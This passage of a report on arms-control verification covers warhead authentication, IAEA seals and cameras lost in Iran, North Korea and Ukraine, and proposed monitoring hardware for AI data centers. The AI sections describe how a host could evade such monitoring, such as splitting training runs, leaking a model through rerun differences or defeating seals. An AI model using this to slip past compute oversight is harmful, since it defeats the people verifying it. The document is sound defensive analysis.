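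The effect of repeated rounds depends on how many times the cheater must succeed. Suppose the parties draw from ten new units before each measurement, and the cheater alters one each time. A host that supplied the units and wanted to pass off three dummy warheads would have to succeed three times in a row, a chance of 0.1 per cent. An inspector who wanted to steal one secret would need to succeed only once. In each round, the altered unit has a 10 per cent chance of being used, a 50 per cent chance of being dismantled and a 40 per cent chance of staying unopened. If the inspector kept trying until an altered unit was either used or dismantled, the theft would succeed one time in six. If the examiners found only half of the alterations in the dismantled units, and the inspector kept trying until caught or successful, it would succeed 29 per cent of the time.

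Engel and Danagoulian propose a stricter version, in which the host may dismantle all but two of n units and the parties use the remaining two interchangeably. They calculate that if two units have been altered, both would escape dismantling with a probability of 2/[n(n − 1)], or about 2 per cent for ten units. If only one has been altered, it would escape with a probability of 2/n, or 20 per cent for ten units. To reduce the probability to one per cent or less, the inspector would have to supply 15 units in the first case and 200 in the second. Fifteen units are enough only if a single altered unit is useless to the cheater.

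### Simpler instruments

Random selection works only if examiners can recognize an alteration, so designers have tried to make instruments easier to examine. White notes that simple systems with open designs are generally easier for both sides to approve. The UK–Norway barrier had replaceable modules made from standard parts. An inspector could ask the host to replace a module and then take the original away for study, but after a measurement, the module that had processed the secret data had to stay.

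An American system built between 2005 and 2008 used commercial hardware and software as far as possible. This made it easier to build but harder to authenticate, because commercial products have many unnecessary functions and their designs are seldom open. The system ran Windows XP from a disc image of about 400 megabytes, whereas the software for each computer in the 2000 demonstration would roughly fit on a floppy disk.

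The same project did simplify two parts. A single 8-bit microcontroller replaced the general-purpose computer that combined the results. Two weak radioactive sources, one long-lived and one short-lived, replaced the battery-powered clock, because the ratio of their signals falls predictably with time.

Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser proposed a different solution in 2019, using computers from the 1980s. Their chips have much larger features that are easier to inspect than those on modern chips, and a manufacturer at that time could hardly have planned to deceive a future warhead inspector. However, someone still has to check the software.

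### A measurement without a digitizer

Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*, removed the software. They compared a test object with a reference object that both sides accept as genuine. In a treaty, the reference object might be the plutonium core of a weapon that inspectors picked at random from a missile base and then kept under seal.

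Their generator sends short pulses of neutrons through the object toward a detector. Slow neutrons arrive later than fast ones, so the arrival time indicates a neutron's energy. Uranium-235 strongly absorbs neutrons with an energy of 8.8 electronvolts, which in this setup arrive after about 56 microseconds. The more uranium-235 there is in the beam, the fewer neutrons the detector counts at that moment.

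Earlier versions recorded the full range of neutron arrival times with a digitizer, which contains far more information than an inspector needs. The new circuit counts neutrons in only two periods, 54 to 58 and 95 to 105 microseconds after the pulse. Uranium does not absorb strongly in the second period, so the ratio of the two counts indicates how much uranium-235 is present. A charging capacitor acts as the timer, and a row of lights shows the count.

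The host also puts a foil of undisclosed thickness in the beam. The same foil stays there for both objects, so the comparison remains valid, but the inspector cannot tell how much of the absorption comes from the weapon.

In the main test, highly enriched uranium gave a ratio of 0.372 ± 0.008 and a depleted-uranium fake gave 0.482 ± 0.016. The difference is about six times its uncertainty. Measurements of the enriched uranium on two days agreed, and a digitizer the team used only as a check gave similar ratios.

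The fake was easy to detect because it contained hardly any uranium-235. If a host removed only a tenth of the uranium-235, the ratio would rise by very roughly 0.01. That is about the uncertainty in comparing two measurements as precise as the one of enriched uranium, so the test would probably not detect the removal. Longer measurements would help if the generator was stable, but on some days its output varied by more than 15 per cent, and the team left those days out of the main result. The team has not yet tested plutonium, or fakes that differ from the reference in shape. Engel and Danagoulian's earlier system, which did use a digitizer, detected a fake of the wrong shape only after they turned it by 45 degrees.

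The circuit has about 500 centimeter-scale parts, such as resistors and transistors, and only 15 of them carry the raw detector signal. Examiners can X-ray each part or test it on a bench. By contrast, Kowitt and colleagues say current techniques cannot rule out hidden logic among the millions of tiny transistors in a modern chip. But they did not authenticate the detector, its power supply, the cables or the neutron generator, and they acknowledge that someone could substitute a malicious part during manufacture or shipping.

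### Comparing an instrument with its earlier behavior

More complex instruments will probably still need software. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) tests a way to check hardware and software together. Before handing over the instrument, the inspector measures a radioactive source at many random settings and keeps the settings secret. After the treaty measurement, the inspector takes the instrument back and repeats the series. If someone has tampered with it in the meantime, some of the results should change.

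Radioactive decay is random, so no two measurements are identical. If a and b are the counts in the same energy channel before and after, the test calculates

(a − b)² / (a + b)

for each of 1,024 channels and takes the average. The average is close to 1 if only chance is at work, and higher if something else has changed.

The team tried two attacks, each with 100 settings:

- **A timed attack.** Hidden code duplicated ten per cent of the counts between 2 and 3 pm, the hour of the treaty inspection, so that a weapon with a tenth of its plutonium missing would look complete. The inspector's random settings included the instrument's clock, which sometimes activated the code. The average exceeded the alarm threshold of 2 in 38 measurements, and never did so on the untampered instrument.
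- **A count-based attack.** Hidden code added or removed counts to bring the total close to an expected value. The average exceeded a threshold of 4 in 70 measurements. The untampered instrument caused one false alarm, possibly because it had just started up.

The excess over 1 grows with the square of the alteration, so code that duplicated one per cent of the counts would need measurements about 100 times as long to be equally detectable. The team also adjusted the thresholds because changes in the surroundings affect this kind of detector.

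The experiment compared one instrument with its own earlier results. Vavrek and colleagues suggest that parties with several copies could test different settings on each to cover more possibilities in the same time. However, tests with ordinary sources would miss code that activates only when it detects weapons-grade material. The method may also be of limited use for information barriers, which have few settings to vary and release only one to six bits.

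### Is authentication still unsolved?

Vavrek and colleagues called authentication "an open problem in arms control" in 2024, and that description is still fair for the problem as a whole. Hosts have certified barriers for real nuclear sites, in the United States in 2000 and later in Russia, but no inspecting state has fully authenticated a complete instrument and then relied on it to verify a rival's warheads.

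Under New START, the parties largely avoided the problem by using simple neutron counters, mainly to confirm that certain objects were not nuclear. The host stored the inspectors' equipment between visits and could partly disassemble it in their presence. The inspectors then checked mainly that the detectors responded to a test source. This may be enough for a counter, but not for an instrument that must distinguish a real warhead from an expensive fake.

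The 2026 circuit is substantial progress because it reduces one part of the problem to examining a few hundred visible components. It also makes random selection more useful, since examiners are much more likely to notice an altered transistor that they can hold. The detector and neutron generator still need to be redesigned so that they are as easy to inspect.

Both sides also have to protect the instrument between examination and use, and the reference weapon once inspectors have chosen it. Engel and Danagoulian rely on seals and joint custody to protect the weapon in transit. But Vavrek and colleagues assume that a host state can defeat most existing seals undetected. If they are right, people from both sides may have to stay with the weapon and the chosen instrument until the measurement is over.

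## Cases in which monitoring was interrupted

Seals and cameras, like human guards, depend on the host's continued permission. Inspectors have lost the use of seals and cameras in North Korea, Ukraine and Iran, for very different reasons. How much they could recover depended on what had happened to the equipment and the material. The table separates four kinds of event, although one crisis can involve several.

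| Event | What may survive | What inspectors have to do |
|---|---|---|
| A device fails | Its earlier records, and those of other devices | Find the cause, and remeasure if nothing else covered the gap |
| The state openly removes a device | Records up to the removal, if the inspectorate has them | Treat the time since then as unknown and set a new starting point |
| Data stop arriving, but the device keeps recording | Possibly the whole record | Collect the stored data and check that nothing is missing |
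| Someone destroys or moves the monitored item | The old measurement, and perhaps the item or its remains | Find the material, identify it and measure it again |

### Failed and damaged devices

Most seal failures are small. *Of Broken Seals and Broken Promises*, by the anthropologist Weichselbraun, describes what she learned about them as an intern at the IAEA. The agency's laboratory in Vienna records each problem with a returned metal seal under a code. A badly tied knot may only count against the inspector, but a slip knot makes the seal "unverified", meaning that the agency can no longer trust that the seal would have shown tampering.

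The response depends on what the seal was protecting. If it closed a box of inspection equipment overnight, resetting the equipment's databases may be enough. If it protected nuclear material, inspectors do not worry about a broken seal below a certain quantity. Above that quantity, they look at the camera pictures, ask the operator about accidents and arrange an urgent visit to recount all the unsealed material. One inspector told Weichselbraun that when a seal comes back unverified, "everyone's trying to come up with a credible story". The operator's story may be credible but false, so the pictures and the recount matter more.

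A more serious case began in June 2021, when an attack damaged a workshop in Karaj, Iran, that made parts for centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium. Iran removed the four IAEA cameras there. When it showed them to inspectors that September, one had been destroyed and its storage medium was missing, and another was badly damaged.

The IAEA installed new cameras in December, but these could not show what the workshop had made in the meantime. Storing a copy of the footage inside the camera helps when a network fails, but not when someone destroys the camera.

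### Data that stopped arriving

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 put the Chornobyl site and the Zaporizhzhya nuclear power plant under Russian control. In early March the IAEA stopped receiving data from its monitoring systems at Chornobyl and, for a time, at Zaporizhzhya. The Zaporizhzhya connection next failed on 30 May, and technicians restored it on 12 June. It then failed again in late June and was working by early July.

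A device can keep recording while its connection is broken, so an interruption does not always leave a gap in the record. During the 13 days from 30 May to 12 June, a camera that took a picture every five minutes would have taken about 3,700, filling less than three per cent of a 150,000-picture card. But a sensor that overwrites its readings after a few days would have lost some of them. Once the connection is restored, inspectors can collect the stored files and check the device's log for power cuts or signs that the housing was opened.

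But for those 13 days nobody in Vienna could have responded to an alarm. That gap would have been too long for plutonium metal but was tolerable for spent reactor fuel, which takes much longer to turn into weapon components.

IAEA staff could not reach the Zaporizhzhya plant until September 2022, which made remote cameras and sensors especially valuable as a source of evidence about the fuel. This equipment could not replace a physical inventory, in which inspectors count and measure the material themselves. The forces occupying the plant also controlled what was in front of the cameras.

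From February 2021, Iran deliberately created a gap in the IAEA's monitoring by letting some of the agency's cameras keep running but withholding the recordings. The agency could have filled the gap later if it had received all the recordings intact. Technicians could not repair this gap as they could a broken connection, because Iran decided whether the agency would ever see them.

### Seals and cameras that states removed

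In December 2002, as an agreement with the United States to freeze its plutonium program collapsed, North Korea cut the IAEA's seals and disabled its cameras at Yongbyon. The equipment had covered a reactor, a fuel factory, a plant for extracting plutonium and a pond with about 8,000 spent fuel rods. The inspectors left at the end of the month. An American delegation that visited in January 2004 found the pond empty. The IAEA had a good record of what the pond had held, but that record did not show where the rods had gone or how much plutonium North Korea had extracted from them.

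Inspectors returned to North Korea in 2007 to monitor a new shutdown. In April 2009, after the UN Security Council condemned its rocket launch, North Korea ended its cooperation and told them to remove their equipment. This time the inspectors took off the seals and switched off the cameras themselves before leaving.

Inspectors who remove their own seals can examine them for earlier tampering and know exactly when monitoring ended. If the host cuts the seals and keeps them, inspectors lose any evidence that someone had secretly opened one months earlier.

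Iran removed seals three times between 2004 and 2006 during a dispute over whether it would suspend enrichment. Weichselbraun shows that the effect on monitoring varied. In 2004, after Iran took seals off centrifuge equipment, the IAEA reported that its monitoring could not be considered effective without them. In August 2005, workers at a uranium conversion plant in Isfahan cut seals and started production, but the agency's surveillance continued. An IAEA spokeswoman said the agency had gone from monitoring a frozen facility to an active one. The Isfahan seals had shown that the plant was idle, and once it was running, inspectors could follow the uranium by other means. In January 2006, Iran removed seals at the Natanz enrichment plant.

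In June 2022, Iran decided to remove all the cameras and monitors that the IAEA had installed under the 2015 nuclear deal, which the United States had left in 2018. According to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), the removal ended the agency's continuity of knowledge about the production and stocks of centrifuges, two of their main components, heavy water and uranium ore concentrate. The agency will not be able to restore this knowledge, according to the report.

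Inspectors could still visit the declared enrichment plants, because Iran's ordinary safeguards agreement covered those sites. Inspectors were at the underground plant at Fordow on 10 June 2025 and at the pilot plant at Natanz the next day. The agency therefore knew much more about the uranium in those plants than about how many centrifuges Iran had made.

### Material at bombed sites

Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined on 22 June. The IAEA stopped its inspections immediately and decided by the end of the month to withdraw its inspectors. The attacks affected seven facilities that had contained declared nuclear material. On the first day of the attacks, Iran's foreign minister wrote that the country would take "special measures" to protect its equipment and materials. Inspectors therefore have to consider that some material may be under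 rubble, some may have leaked, and Iran may have moved some.

The most sensitive material is uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026) puts the stock at 440.9 kilograms on 13 June 2025, of which inspectors had verified 432.9 kilograms. The agency can no longer say how large the stock is or where it is.

Some monitoring resumed at undamaged facilities. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026), dated 27 February, reported that inspectors had visited each of them at least once since the attacks, except a power plant in the early stages of construction that had no nuclear material. The next day the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, and inspections stopped. Inspectors returned to the Bushehr power plant from 1 to 3 June. The UK government's statement to the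 IAEA's board, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), said that Iran then allowed no access to any nuclear facility during the period covered by the agency's September report.

The latest IAEA report, sent to member states on 13 November 2026, is confidential. The Associated Press article *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat* (2026) reported another inspection at Bushehr from 12 to 15 September but none at the bombed sites. It described Bushehr as the only facility inspected since June 2025. That description fits only the months since the February attacks, because inspectors also visited other undamaged sites between June 2025 and those attacks.

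The IAEA aims to verify highly enriched uranium every month, but by November 2026 its inspectors had not verified Iran's stock for 17 months. In June 2026 the agency's board noted in a resolution (IAEA, 2026) that the agency had been unable to draw a conclusion in its safeguards report for 2025.

Satellite images have replaced little of the information lost when monitoring was interrupted. In February 2026 the IAEA reported regular vehicle traffic near the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan, where Iran had stored uranium enriched up to 20 per cent and up to 60 per cent. The images could not show whether the vehicles carried uranium, rubble or building materials, so the agency asked to check the contents of the tunnels.

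Monitoring had not begun at one site, a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Iran told the IAEA about the plant on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing began that day. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) quotes the November report as saying that the agency does not know the plant's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material. Inspectors would have no earlier count, measurement or seal to compare against, so they would have to start from the beginning.

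### How inspectors restore the record

When inspectors regain access, they can work through the surviving evidence roughly in this order:

1. They examine seals and enclosures before anyone disturbs them.
2. They collect stored pictures and readings, and check them for gaps and false signatures.
3. They count the items and compare their identifiers with the old list.
4. They remeasure all the items or a random sample.
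5. They use operating records to estimate what the facility produced or consumed during the gap, and compare the result with what they have measured.

Intact seals can save much remeasurement, but the inspectorate has to decide how far to trust a seal that the host could reach for a year or more while no inspectors visited.

Even counting nuclear material is difficult at a bombed site. In *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?*, Rauf (2025), a former head of verification policy at the IAEA, warns of unexploded bombs and toxic uranium compounds. He suggests that the agency's teams help Iran recover the material and sort it by composition and enrichment. The teams could start from the agency's count of tagged uranium cylinders from shortly before the attacks.

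### How many items to remeasure

A simple count reveals an item that has vanished, but not one that the host has emptied or replaced with a dummy. To find those, inspectors have to measure items, and a random sample may be enough. The approximate sample size is

n ≈ N(1 − β^(1/d)),

where

- n is the number of items to check;
- N is the total number of items;
- d is the number of items whose material is missing;
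- β is the chance of missing all d of them that the inspectorate is willing to accept.

If inspectors check n of N items, they leave out any particular item with probability 1 − n/N and all d bad items with probability of about (1 − n/N)^d. Setting this second probability equal to β and solving for n gives the formula.

Suppose a store has 400 cans, the material from four is missing, and the inspectorate accepts a 10 per cent chance of missing all four. Then

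n ≈ 400 × (1 − 0.1^(1/4)) ≈ 400 × (1 − 0.562) ≈ 175.

Inspectors do not know d in advance, so they choose it by dividing the smallest loss they want to detect by the amount in each item. The IAEA treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a first bomb. If each can holds two kilograms, a host would have to empty four. The table shows how the sample changes with the number of cans emptied.

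| Cans with missing material, out of 400 | Cans to check for a 10% chance of missing them all |
|---|---|
| 1 | 360 |
| 2 | 274 |
| 4 | 175 |
| 10 | 82 |

A host could also take 100 grams from each of 80 cans. A sample of about 11 cans would then probably include one of them, but the instrument would have to detect that five per cent of that can's plutonium was missing. Inspectors therefore often combine many quick checks for empty cans with a few precise measurements.

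The calculation also assumes that inspectors choose the cans at random and recognize every bad can they check. If they recognize only 90 per cent of them, the chance of missing all four rises from 10 to about 14 per cent.

Surviving seals reduce the number of cans that inspectors have to measure. If 300 of the 400 cans still have seals that inspectors trust, the four bad cans must be among the other 100, and measuring 44 of those gives the same confidence. If the trust is misplaced, though, the material may be missing from cans that nobody measures.

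Sampling would save little effort with Iran's most enriched uranium. Rauf estimates that it could fit in 16 or more cylinders, each about a meter long. If there were 16, each would hold nearly 28 kilograms, and two could contain enough for a bomb. Under the sampling formula, inspectors would have to check 11 of the 16, so they might as well check them all.

### Reconstructing production

If a plant kept running during the gap, inspectors also need to estimate how much material it produced. In an enrichment plant, the uranium-235 that goes in must leave in either the product or the waste. Suppose the records show that 1,000 kilograms of natural uranium went in, containing 7.1 kilograms of uranium-235. Inspectors measure 900 kilograms of waste at 0.3 per cent, which contains 2.7 kilograms. The 100 kilograms of product should then contain 4.4 kilograms, an enrichment of about 4.4 per cent. If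 the operator presents 100 kilograms at 3.5 per cent, 0.9 kilograms of uranium-235 are unaccounted for.

The method works only if the waste is still there to measure and the record of what went in is accurate. If a host fed in extra uranium and hid both the resulting product and waste, the balance would not change.

Estimates based on past production rates are reliable over short gaps in monitoring. The IAEA calculated that Iran's stock of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent grew by 32.3 kilograms between 17 May and 13 June 2025, or about 1.2 kilograms a day. The eight kilograms that inspectors had not verified were about a week's production, so a ten per cent error in the rate would hardly matter. Over a year of unobserved production at the same rate, a ten per cent error would be 44 kilograms, or about enough for one bomb, judging by the Associated Press report that the head of the IAEA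 thought the whole stock could be enough for as many as ten.

### What remeasurement cannot recover

Inspectors can remeasure what is present now, but this cannot tell them how many centrifuges a workshop made while monitoring was interrupted, because finished machines can be removed without leaving a trace in the material that remains. Before the attacks of June 2025, inspectors knew of more than 20,000 centrifuges in Iran's three enrichment plants. Counting them again would not reveal whether another thousand were stored elsewhere.

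Purchase records, machine logs and leftover raw material might narrow the range of estimates. But the host provides all of this evidence, and a single undeclared shipment of carbon fiber could make the estimate too low. The IAEA therefore regards its knowledge of Iran's centrifuges as permanently lost, though it still asks to verify the uranium.

In 1994 North Korea unloaded the fuel from its reactor at Yongbyon without letting inspectors record where in the reactor selected rods had been. Inspectors had wanted to use the rods' positions and radioactivity to work out how the reactor had operated in earlier years, and whether North Korea had made more plutonium than it declared. They could still count the rods in the storage pond, but the rods had been mixed up and their original positions could no longer be determined.

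An inspectorate with a limited budget should give its most reliable recording equipment to activities that leave little physical evidence, such as making centrifuges. If monitoring is interrupted, inspectors can still measure a drum of uranium again later, provided it stays where it is.

### Open removal as a warning

Some people regard an openly broken seal as a success, since the inspectorate learns from it that something has changed. The removal of seals and cameras at Yongbyon in 2002 supports this view. Other governments knew within days that the spent fuel was no longer under control, when the rods were probably still in the pond. The IAEA estimates that turning the plutonium in such fuel into weapon components takes one to three months.

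The warning did not stop North Korea from testing a nuclear bomb in October 2006. The seals had worked, but a warning is useful only if someone can respond before the state has used the material, and inspectors can't provide a second warning once they have left.

A broken seal also gives little evidence of why someone broke it. Weichselbraun found that participants in the dispute with Iran hardly remembered the seal removals of 2004, although these had damaged monitoring more than the removals of 2005. The later removals caused an international crisis because Iran had by then agreed with three European governments to suspend the work. That agreement influenced governments' reactions more than the loss of information did.

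When a state removes seals openly, this does not show that they would have detected a secret removal. The state may have acted openly because it found the seals too hard to defeat, or because it had no reason to hide what it was doing. After an attack or a power failure, the state can blame someone else for the interruption, possibly correctly.

The open removal of seals should count as a success for material that takes months to turn into a weapon, if governments have agreed beforehand how they will respond. It is a poor substitute for continued monitoring where inspectors lose information immediately. After Iran removed the cameras from its centrifuge workshops in 2022, everyone knew they were gone, but inspectors could no longer reconstruct the total number of centrifuges as Iran built more.

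## Seals and sensors proposed for AI data centers

Governments that agreed to limit the most powerful AI systems would have trouble verifying compliance, because a computation, like the manufacture of a centrifuge, leaves little for an inspector to measure afterwards. Companies develop and operate these systems on thousands of specialized chips in data centers, and a chip used to answer customers' questions can be switched to training a forbidden system within hours. No such treaty exists, but engineers have begun designing monitoring equipment for one, and several have borrowed ideas from nuclear verification.

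### What the equipment would have to show

An AI agreement might require equipment to show which chips are at a site, whether they stay there, and whether the host's account of their use is true.

Tags, seals and cameras suit the first two tasks. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests that inspectors could start immediately by visiting data centers, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure no chips are removed. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also rates inspections as ready for use, though labor-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) says IAEA-grade cameras would be ideal but are not commercially available, and suggests an ordinary security camera with a built-in security chip instead. It is unclear whether that model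 records the time and place in its pictures.

An inspector can infer from an intact seal most of what matters about uranium stored in a drum. But a sealed server keeps running, and programs and data reach it through a cable without leaving a mark on the enclosure. Every seal in the building could be intact while the chips train a system that the agreement forbids. The inspector needs evidence about the computing itself, which is also what the host most wants to keep secret.

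Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide verification into declared and undeclared uses. For declared uses, inspectors must confirm that AI models and their outputs were produced as the host claims and have the properties the agreement requires. For undeclared uses, they must confirm that known data centers did no other work and that no hidden data centers exist. Equipment at known sites cannot reveal hidden data centers, just as IAEA seals cannot reveal an undeclared enrichment plant.

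Gaps in monitoring are also harder to repair for AI chips than for uranium, which inspectors can measure again. In a week, 100,000 unobserved chips could do 16.8 million chip-hours of work, about four-fifths of what Meta's 16,384 chips could do in a 54-day stretch of training Llama 3. Inspectors could count the chips afterwards, but the count would not show what the chips had computed.

A seal that protects the wiring can restrict how chips are used. Chips that train a large model together must exchange huge amounts of data, whereas answering text requests, a kind of inference (running a finished model), needs little traffic with the outside. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast links to each other but an outside connection too slow for them to join a larger training run. Experiments in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, from the Machine Intelligence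 Research Institute (MIRI), an American AI safety group, support the idea that such limits separate training from inference. Inspectors could seal the connectors and check these seals like any others. The limit would not stop the host from running an unapproved model on those 128 chips.

### A second processor in a sealed enclosure

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes adding a second, much simpler processor to each AI chip and protecting both with a secure enclosure. This "guarantee processor" would check how the host used the chip and issue a signed certificate. Petrie and Aarne (2025) work out the engineering in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*.

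The main attraction is privacy, because the host's models and data never have to leave the device. The guarantee processor can also be small enough for outsiders to examine, and its designers can publish its design without revealing the AI chip's trade secrets. In the strongest version, everything that enters or leaves the AI chip passes through the guarantee processor, so inspectors don't have to understand or trust the AI chip. IFP's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware Based Verification* argues that monitoring is hard to make secure enough without grounding it in hardware, since there are many cheap ways to tamper with software.

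Petrie and Aarne explain how the processors could enforce a limit on the number of operations used to train one model. Each processor keeps a log of its own chip's operations and sends the log along with any data. The receiving processor copies the entries into its own log, keeping the highest figure for each chip. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. A's log then contains 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, or 3,000 in total. A single running total would have counted A's work twice and reached 5,000. For a million chips, the log would take up roughly 30 megabytes, compared with the gigabytes that chips normally exchange.

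A host might try to evade the limit by splitting a forbidden training run into several permitted ones and carrying the partly trained model from each to the next. To counter this, the processors could delay data of unexplained origin. With a limit of 10²⁶ operations per run and a three-month delay between runs, reaching 10²⁷ operations would take about two and a half years.

A tamper-evident enclosure is enough to verify past use, provided that someone inspects it. If the parties want a guarantee about future use, the enclosure must also disable the chip before an intruder can bypass the processor, for instance by discharging capacitors through the chip. The enclosure could contain a PUF, like the foil envelopes whose electrical properties generate a key. Petrie and Aarne recommend starting with tamper-evident enclosures, which probably need no battery or self-destruct mechanism. They estimate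 that adapting existing methods to data centers would take two to ten person-years.

Building the processor into new AI chips would take much longer. Petrie and Aarne estimate 3.7 to 7.9 years, including the time for older chips to become obsolete. A quicker option is to replace the network card, which already handles the chip's traffic with most of the cluster. Some AI chips also have security features that could be used to verify the software they run, but researchers have repeatedly found serious flaws in trusted hardware of this kind.

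### Taps and sensors outside the chips

Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification. One uses security features in the chips, two use external devices, and the other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence. They claim that each layer, if fully developed, could verify compliance on its own, in which case a host would have to deceive all six.

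External devices are attractive because inspectors could add them to chips already in use. Network taps copy the data that chips exchange, so a secure computer can compare it with the work the host declared. Analog sensors measure physical quantities such as power consumption, which indicate how hard the chips are working.

Inspectors could use the sensors to account for computing time much as they account for uranium in an enrichment plant. Suppose power meters show that 10,000 chips were busy for 90 per cent of a week, or about 1.5 million chip-hours. The host declares a list of jobs, and inspectors rerun a sample of them in a secure facility to check that they are genuine. If the declared jobs should have taken 1.2 million chip-hours, the host has to explain the remaining 300,000.

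A host could account for the gap by falsely claiming that its declared jobs ran inefficiently. Inspectors would therefore need a reliable estimate of how fast each job could have run, which Baker and colleagues list among the unsolved problems. Others include detecting programs written to pass a partial rerun and building tamper-proof enclosures for servers. Baker and colleagues found a plausible way to address every difficulty they identified, but they expect hosts to be able to circumvent the chip-based and external layers until research has made substantial progress. The three layers that rely on people need less preparation, but their effectiveness depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

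### Hashing all traffic at the boundary

External taps still need electronics that both sides can accept. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, designed a gateway that avoids this requirement. Instead of monitoring each chip, it records a fingerprint of everything that enters or leaves the cluster. The fingerprint is a hash, like those that surveillance cameras calculate for their pictures. The procedure works roughly as follows:

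1. A customer's request reaches the data center, which decrypts it and passes it through the gateway. The answer later goes out the same way.
2. The gateway overwrites technical fields in which the host could hide messages, and releases the data packets on a fixed schedule. Both sides contribute to the random numbers it needs, so neither can control them.
3. It calculates one hash for each agreed group of packets.
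4. The hashes, and nothing else, travel to the inspector through an optical fiber. A splitter in the fiber gives the host an identical copy, so the host can recalculate the hashes and confirm that no secrets went with them.
5. The host stores the original data and notes which requests and answers each hash covers.
6. Later, the inspector picks a hash and demands the matching data.
7. The host delivers the data to a secure facility, which recalculates the hash, reruns the request on the declared model and compares the answers.

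Suppose each hash covers 150 packets, and two answers take up 120 and 70 packets. The first hash then covers the whole first answer and 30 packets of the second. If the inspector chooses that hash, the host has to produce both requests and the matching parts of both answers, and it fails the check if it has lost the data. The host cannot substitute an innocent conversation, because nobody knows a practical way to construct different data with the same hash.

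The optical splitter allows the two sides to do without a shared processor. In its simplest form, it is made of fused strands of glass fiber, which both sides can examine under a microscope. Each side uses its own electronics to check what the other side's electronics send.

Storage would be affordable. Cankaya and colleagues assume 100,000 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, stored inefficiently at 200 bytes per token. The host would have to store 1,260 petabytes a year, which would fill 45,000 large hard disks costing about €22.5 million, less than one per cent of the cost of such a data center. More efficient packaging could cut the volume by several orders of magnitude.

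Hashes of very short messages could reveal secrets to the inspector. If each hash covered a single token from a vocabulary of 200,000, the inspector could calculate all 200,000 possible hashes in advance and use them to read the host's traffic. Computing each hash over more data, such as 100 packets, makes guessing impractical.

The largest remaining weakness is that a host could smuggle data out through small differences between an original answer and its rerun. The check has to tolerate these differences because chips round numbers in slightly different ways, so rerunning a request does not always give exactly the same answer. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that in the worst case, with 200,000 chips working at full capacity, a one-terabyte model could leave the building in under three days. Exact reruns would close this channel. Cankaya's later working draft, *A System Overview for Near-Term,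 Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, argues that they are possible if the host logs details such as how many requests the chips processed together. The software that demonstrates this is a proof of concept and still slow.

The gateway is meant to stop the results of a secret computation from leaving unrecorded, though it does not directly prevent the computation itself. It works only if there is no other way out of the building. Cankaya and colleagues leave this physical problem to others. Seals and cameras would be most useful here, because an inspector would have to know that nobody had added a cable, opened the gateway or carried out a disk.

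### How many seals repairs would open

Inspectors can return to a store of spent fuel after months and find every cask as they left it. A large data center needs repairs every day. In the 54 days of Llama 3 training, Meta recorded 419 interruptions on its 16,384 chips. From this, Cankaya and colleagues derive a rate of about one unexpected hardware failure per 50,000 chip-hours. A data center with 100,000 chips would then have

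100,000 × 168 / 50,000 = 336 failures a week.

If each failure meant opening one sealed server, staff would break a seal every half hour, or about 17,500 a year. The IAEA verified 25,800 seals and similar devices worldwide in 2024. A site with 200,000 chips would exceed that number, with about 35,000 openings a year (672 a week).

This is an order-of-magnitude estimate. Meta counted interruptions, not opened servers, and staff could presumably fix some failures by restarting a machine, but the figure also leaves out planned maintenance. Even if only a quarter of the failures required opening a server, there would be 84 openings a week.

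Larger enclosures would mean fewer seals, but staff would have to open each enclosure more often. The table assumes 100,000 chips and one opening per failure.

| Chips per enclosure | Enclosures | Average time between openings of one enclosure | Chips exposed each week, counting repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 5.7 years | 336 |
| 8 | 12,500 | 37 weeks | 2,700 |
| 72 | 1,390 | 4 weeks | 24,000 |

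Petrie and Aarne would prefer never to reopen an enclosure, so they suggest including spare chips. A rack of 72 chips would have about three failures a quarter. With six spares, the rack would have a 96 per cent chance of lasting the quarter unopened, if failures are independent and each disables one chip for good. Six spares add eight per cent to the number of chips. Petrie and Aarne guess that operators would accept extra costs of one or two per cent in typical cases, five per cent to satisfy regulations, and 20 per cent if leaders strongly supported the agreement.

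Frequent repairs also make tampering easier to hide. If repairs required one opening every half hour, operators would almost certainly have to both attach and remove seals, which the IAEA has not allowed, and the inspector would depend on camera records of each repair. By Johnston's two-per-cent rule of thumb, one site would also produce about seven doubtful seals a week.

Tampering is in one respect easier to detect in AI data centers than in plutonium stores, because a host would have to tamper with more items. A few cans of plutonium could hold enough for a bomb, but the AI projects that Baker and colleagues want to monitor use thousands of chips for months. A host that tampered with 125 of 12,500 servers would gain 1,000 chips. If inspectors checked 300 servers at random, they would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of the 125. Petrie and Aarne use similar reasoning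 to defend imperfect seals. They accept that some Cold War seals could apparently be broken, but think that a host could hardly do this to a large share of its chips without detection.

The argument depends on how often inspectors recognize a tampered seal. If they recognize one in ten, their chance of finding a violation among the 300 servers falls to 26 per cent. Inspecting more seals does not help if the host can defeat every seal of that type without leaving a visible trace.

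### Cooling, cables and secrets

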